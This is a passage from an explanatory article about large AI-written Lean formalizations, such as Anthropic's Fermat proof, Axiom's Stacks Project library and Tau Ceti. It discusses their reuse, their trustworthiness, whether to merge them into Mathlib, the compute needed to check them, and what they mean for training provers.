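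Nine days later, Axiom released a second library, on algebraic geometry. It formalizes the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages that mathematicians have been writing together since 2005. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* credits the Lean and Mathlib communities with the groundwork that made the formalization possible.

| Project | Lines of Lean | Human work it started from | What AI added |
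|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | Mathlib, the published proof and two Lean projects | Missing number theory, mostly in special cases |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | 500,000, later 200,000 | The published proof | A complete formal proof |
| ATLAS | Not stated by Hales | 26 textbooks | Lean versions of a large part of them |
| Tau Ceti | Over 3 million by October | Mathlib and the roadmaps | A general library on top of Mathlib |
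| Finite simple groups | 43.1 million | The published proof | A complete formal proof, with repairs |
| Stacks Project | About 16 million | The reference work and Mathlib | A library of algebraic geometry |

### Can later proofs use the code?

Mathlib saves work because other people's proofs cite it. The clearest sign that an AI-written library can do the same is that the statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on Tau Ceti, though Axiom may have contributed some of Tau Ceti's code itself. Anthropic and Hales name no later proof that builds on the Fermat, sphere-packing or ATLAS code. Axiom's own libraries had been public for little more than a month by early December, so it is too early to judge them.

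The Fermat code would be hard to reuse because of the way the agents wrote it. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with Buzzard's project, and Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The separation that let the agents work in parallel also gave them little reason to share small lemmas.

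The proof is also tied closely to one version of Lean. Moving it from version 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. An AI system can make such repairs, but someone has to keep paying for them. A proof that nobody updates soon becomes useless to people on newer versions.

Tau Ceti's design avoids some of these problems. Every hour, a program looks for a recent working version of Mathlib, and AI workers repair whatever the update breaks. Reviewers must check whether new code is general enough and reuses existing results. Prove2Me encourages reuse by giving contributors credit for a statement when other proofs import it, much as researchers gain from citations.

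Human guidance can also make AI-written code more useful. Taylor describes a Banach lattice library that the mathematician David Muñoz-Lahoz created with AI. The library covered the field's core theory within two months, and Muñoz-Lahoz then taught other mathematicians to contribute. Taylor contrasts this approach, in which a person guides the definitions and statements, with having AI write the code with little human input.

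### What people still have to read

Mathlib also gives people a reason to trust a statement. The final statement of the Fermat proof uses only basic terms that Mathlib already had, so a reader can trust the theorem without reading any of the 13 million lines. A mistake in Claude's definition of a modular curve could have made the proof fail, but it could not have changed what the final theorem states.

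This protection disappears when someone reuses the intermediate results. If they prove that a certain curve is modular in Claude's sense, the meaning of the new theorem depends on Claude's definition. In its documentation, Anthropic warns against citing these results as formalizations of the general classical theorems. The classification of finite simple groups has the same problem in its main statement, which relies on unchecked definitions in Tau Ceti.

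Chen and colleagues propose limiting what people must read. Before agents start on a large project in Prove2Me, a person must individually approve the main theorem, the definitions it needs, and a few important intermediate results. Agents can then add any number of lemmas without human review, because a lemma matters only if it helps prove one of the approved statements.

To help people who can't read Lean, a separate AI agent translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, which a person can then compare with the original text. The agent is given the Lean code but not the original, so it can't just repeat what the author meant. For one statement, from a problem posed by Erdős, the translation made explicit that the statement also covered n = 0 and that its two sets didn't have to be related.

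This makes the reading easier but adds another AI system that can make mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the statements that AI had proved were faithful to the originals. They still require a person to make the final judgement.

Tau Ceti's founders also say that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. They are working on ways to audit long chains of definitions quickly, and they expect trust to grow as the library gains theorems about each definition. Independent work can also help. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (unrelated to Meta's ATLAS), constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves facts about them, such as their size. If a proof in Lean showed that these groups match the ones in Tau Ceti, the main remaining worry for those 15 would be a mistake shared by both versions. The other 11, including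 the Monster, would still need a separate check.

### Whether to merge AI-written code into Mathlib

The case for merging AI-written libraries into Mathlib is that much of the theory it lacks now exists in some form. Rewriting it all by hand would take years, and Mathlib already had more than 2,600 open pull requests in mid-2026. Without a shared library, several companies may also build incompatible versions of the same objects, whereas every prover could use a single version in Mathlib.

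But the Fermat code is not ready to merge into Mathlib. According to Claude's assessment, more than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, and Anthropic published the code without comments. The definitions are often too narrow, whereas Mathlib's theorems are meant to be general enough to use in many places. Mathlib also requires contributors to understand everything they submit, which no person could do for millions of machine-written lines.

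The volume alone would overwhelm reviewers. Tau Ceti limits a typical pull request to 3,000 added lines. At that size, the Fermat code would need at least 3,500 pull requests even without boilerplate, which is more than there are in Mathlib's whole queue.

People who favour reuse and people who worry about quality could both accept having Mathlib contributors adapt AI-written code. Tau Ceti doesn't submit its code to Mathlib, but Mathlib contributors may take parts of it and improve them. Claude's assessment recommends something similar for the Fermat code, with people leading the work and using the files as a reference. This would keep Mathlib's standards and still save effort, because the AI version shows that a particular set of definitions is enough for a proof. Human review would still limit Mathlib's growth.

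Buzzard is continuing his own Fermat project for related reasons. Unlike Anthropic's code, the project adds basic objects from modern number theory to Mathlib and will produce a document that helps people explore the modern proof.

### Checking tens of millions of lines

Checking an ordinary proof in Lean takes so little compute that a training program can do it thousands of times, but checking projects as large as these takes much more. On the 96-core machine that Anthropic lent Buzzard, the Fermat proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, though it has only about five times as many lines.

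According to Claude's assessment, a full build took 5 hours and 52 minutes, or about 560 hours of work for a single core. At the same speed per line, the classification of finite simple groups would take about 19 hours on that machine. A library of a billion lines, the size some Lean users have proposed, would take around 18 days.

External kernels add further work, because Lean has to write out the proof terms and each kernel has to read them. De Moura warns that the current method does not scale to the largest developments. The external kernel Nanoda checked the 13-million-line Fermat proof with some tuning, but de Moura points to another project that already has over 50 million lines.

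He plans to add binary export files, which would be smaller and quicker to read than text. He also plans to add incremental checking, which would record the declarations that have already passed so that a kernel checks only new or changed ones. Incremental checking could help training most, since thousands of attempts may use the same library. It would help less after a change to the kernel itself, when a cautious developer would want to check everything again.

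Developers can also save time by downloading files that someone else has compiled, as most Mathlib users do. Tau Ceti provides such files and runs security audits on the versions it recommends. But anyone who uses the compiled files trusts the computer that produced them, so for an important result someone still has to rebuild the project from its source code.

### Did these systems learn from Lean's rewards?

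For the Fermat result, Anthropic used a general-purpose research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and gave it Lean as a tool. The company does not say whether the model's training included rewards from Lean, though a general-purpose model may well have had some. The result therefore shows neither that a prover trained by formal-proof RL can supply its own library nor that such training is unnecessary.

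Other projects on Prove2Me used general-purpose commercial models. In one, six agents running on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol formalized a textbook on decision-making under uncertainty in 13 days, writing 151,000 lines. Chen and colleagues put the cost of the subscriptions at about $400. An earlier project used 30,000 agents and spent an estimated $100,000 to formalize a combinatorics textbook in 130,000 lines. The platform may explain some of the difference, but the newer project also had stronger models, and its subscription prices are not comparable with the older project's metered prices.

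In a basic pass-or-fail training loop, a useful lemma that the model proves along the way is lost when the attempt ends. An agent on Prove2Me can state a new lemma, leave it to another agent, and cite it days later. A developer could add a store of lemmas to a training loop, but would then have to decide how to reward a lemma that becomes useful only much later.

The finished libraries could also help a prover that trains in the ordinary way. The Fermat proof files contain about 533,000 small lemmas. Even if two in five are repeats, more than 300,000 remain, about as many theorems as Mathlib has. Many are probably too specialised to be worth citing, but they come with proofs that Lean has accepted. A wrong name or a mismatch with the textbook matters less in training, because the prover still gets practice from proving the lemma.
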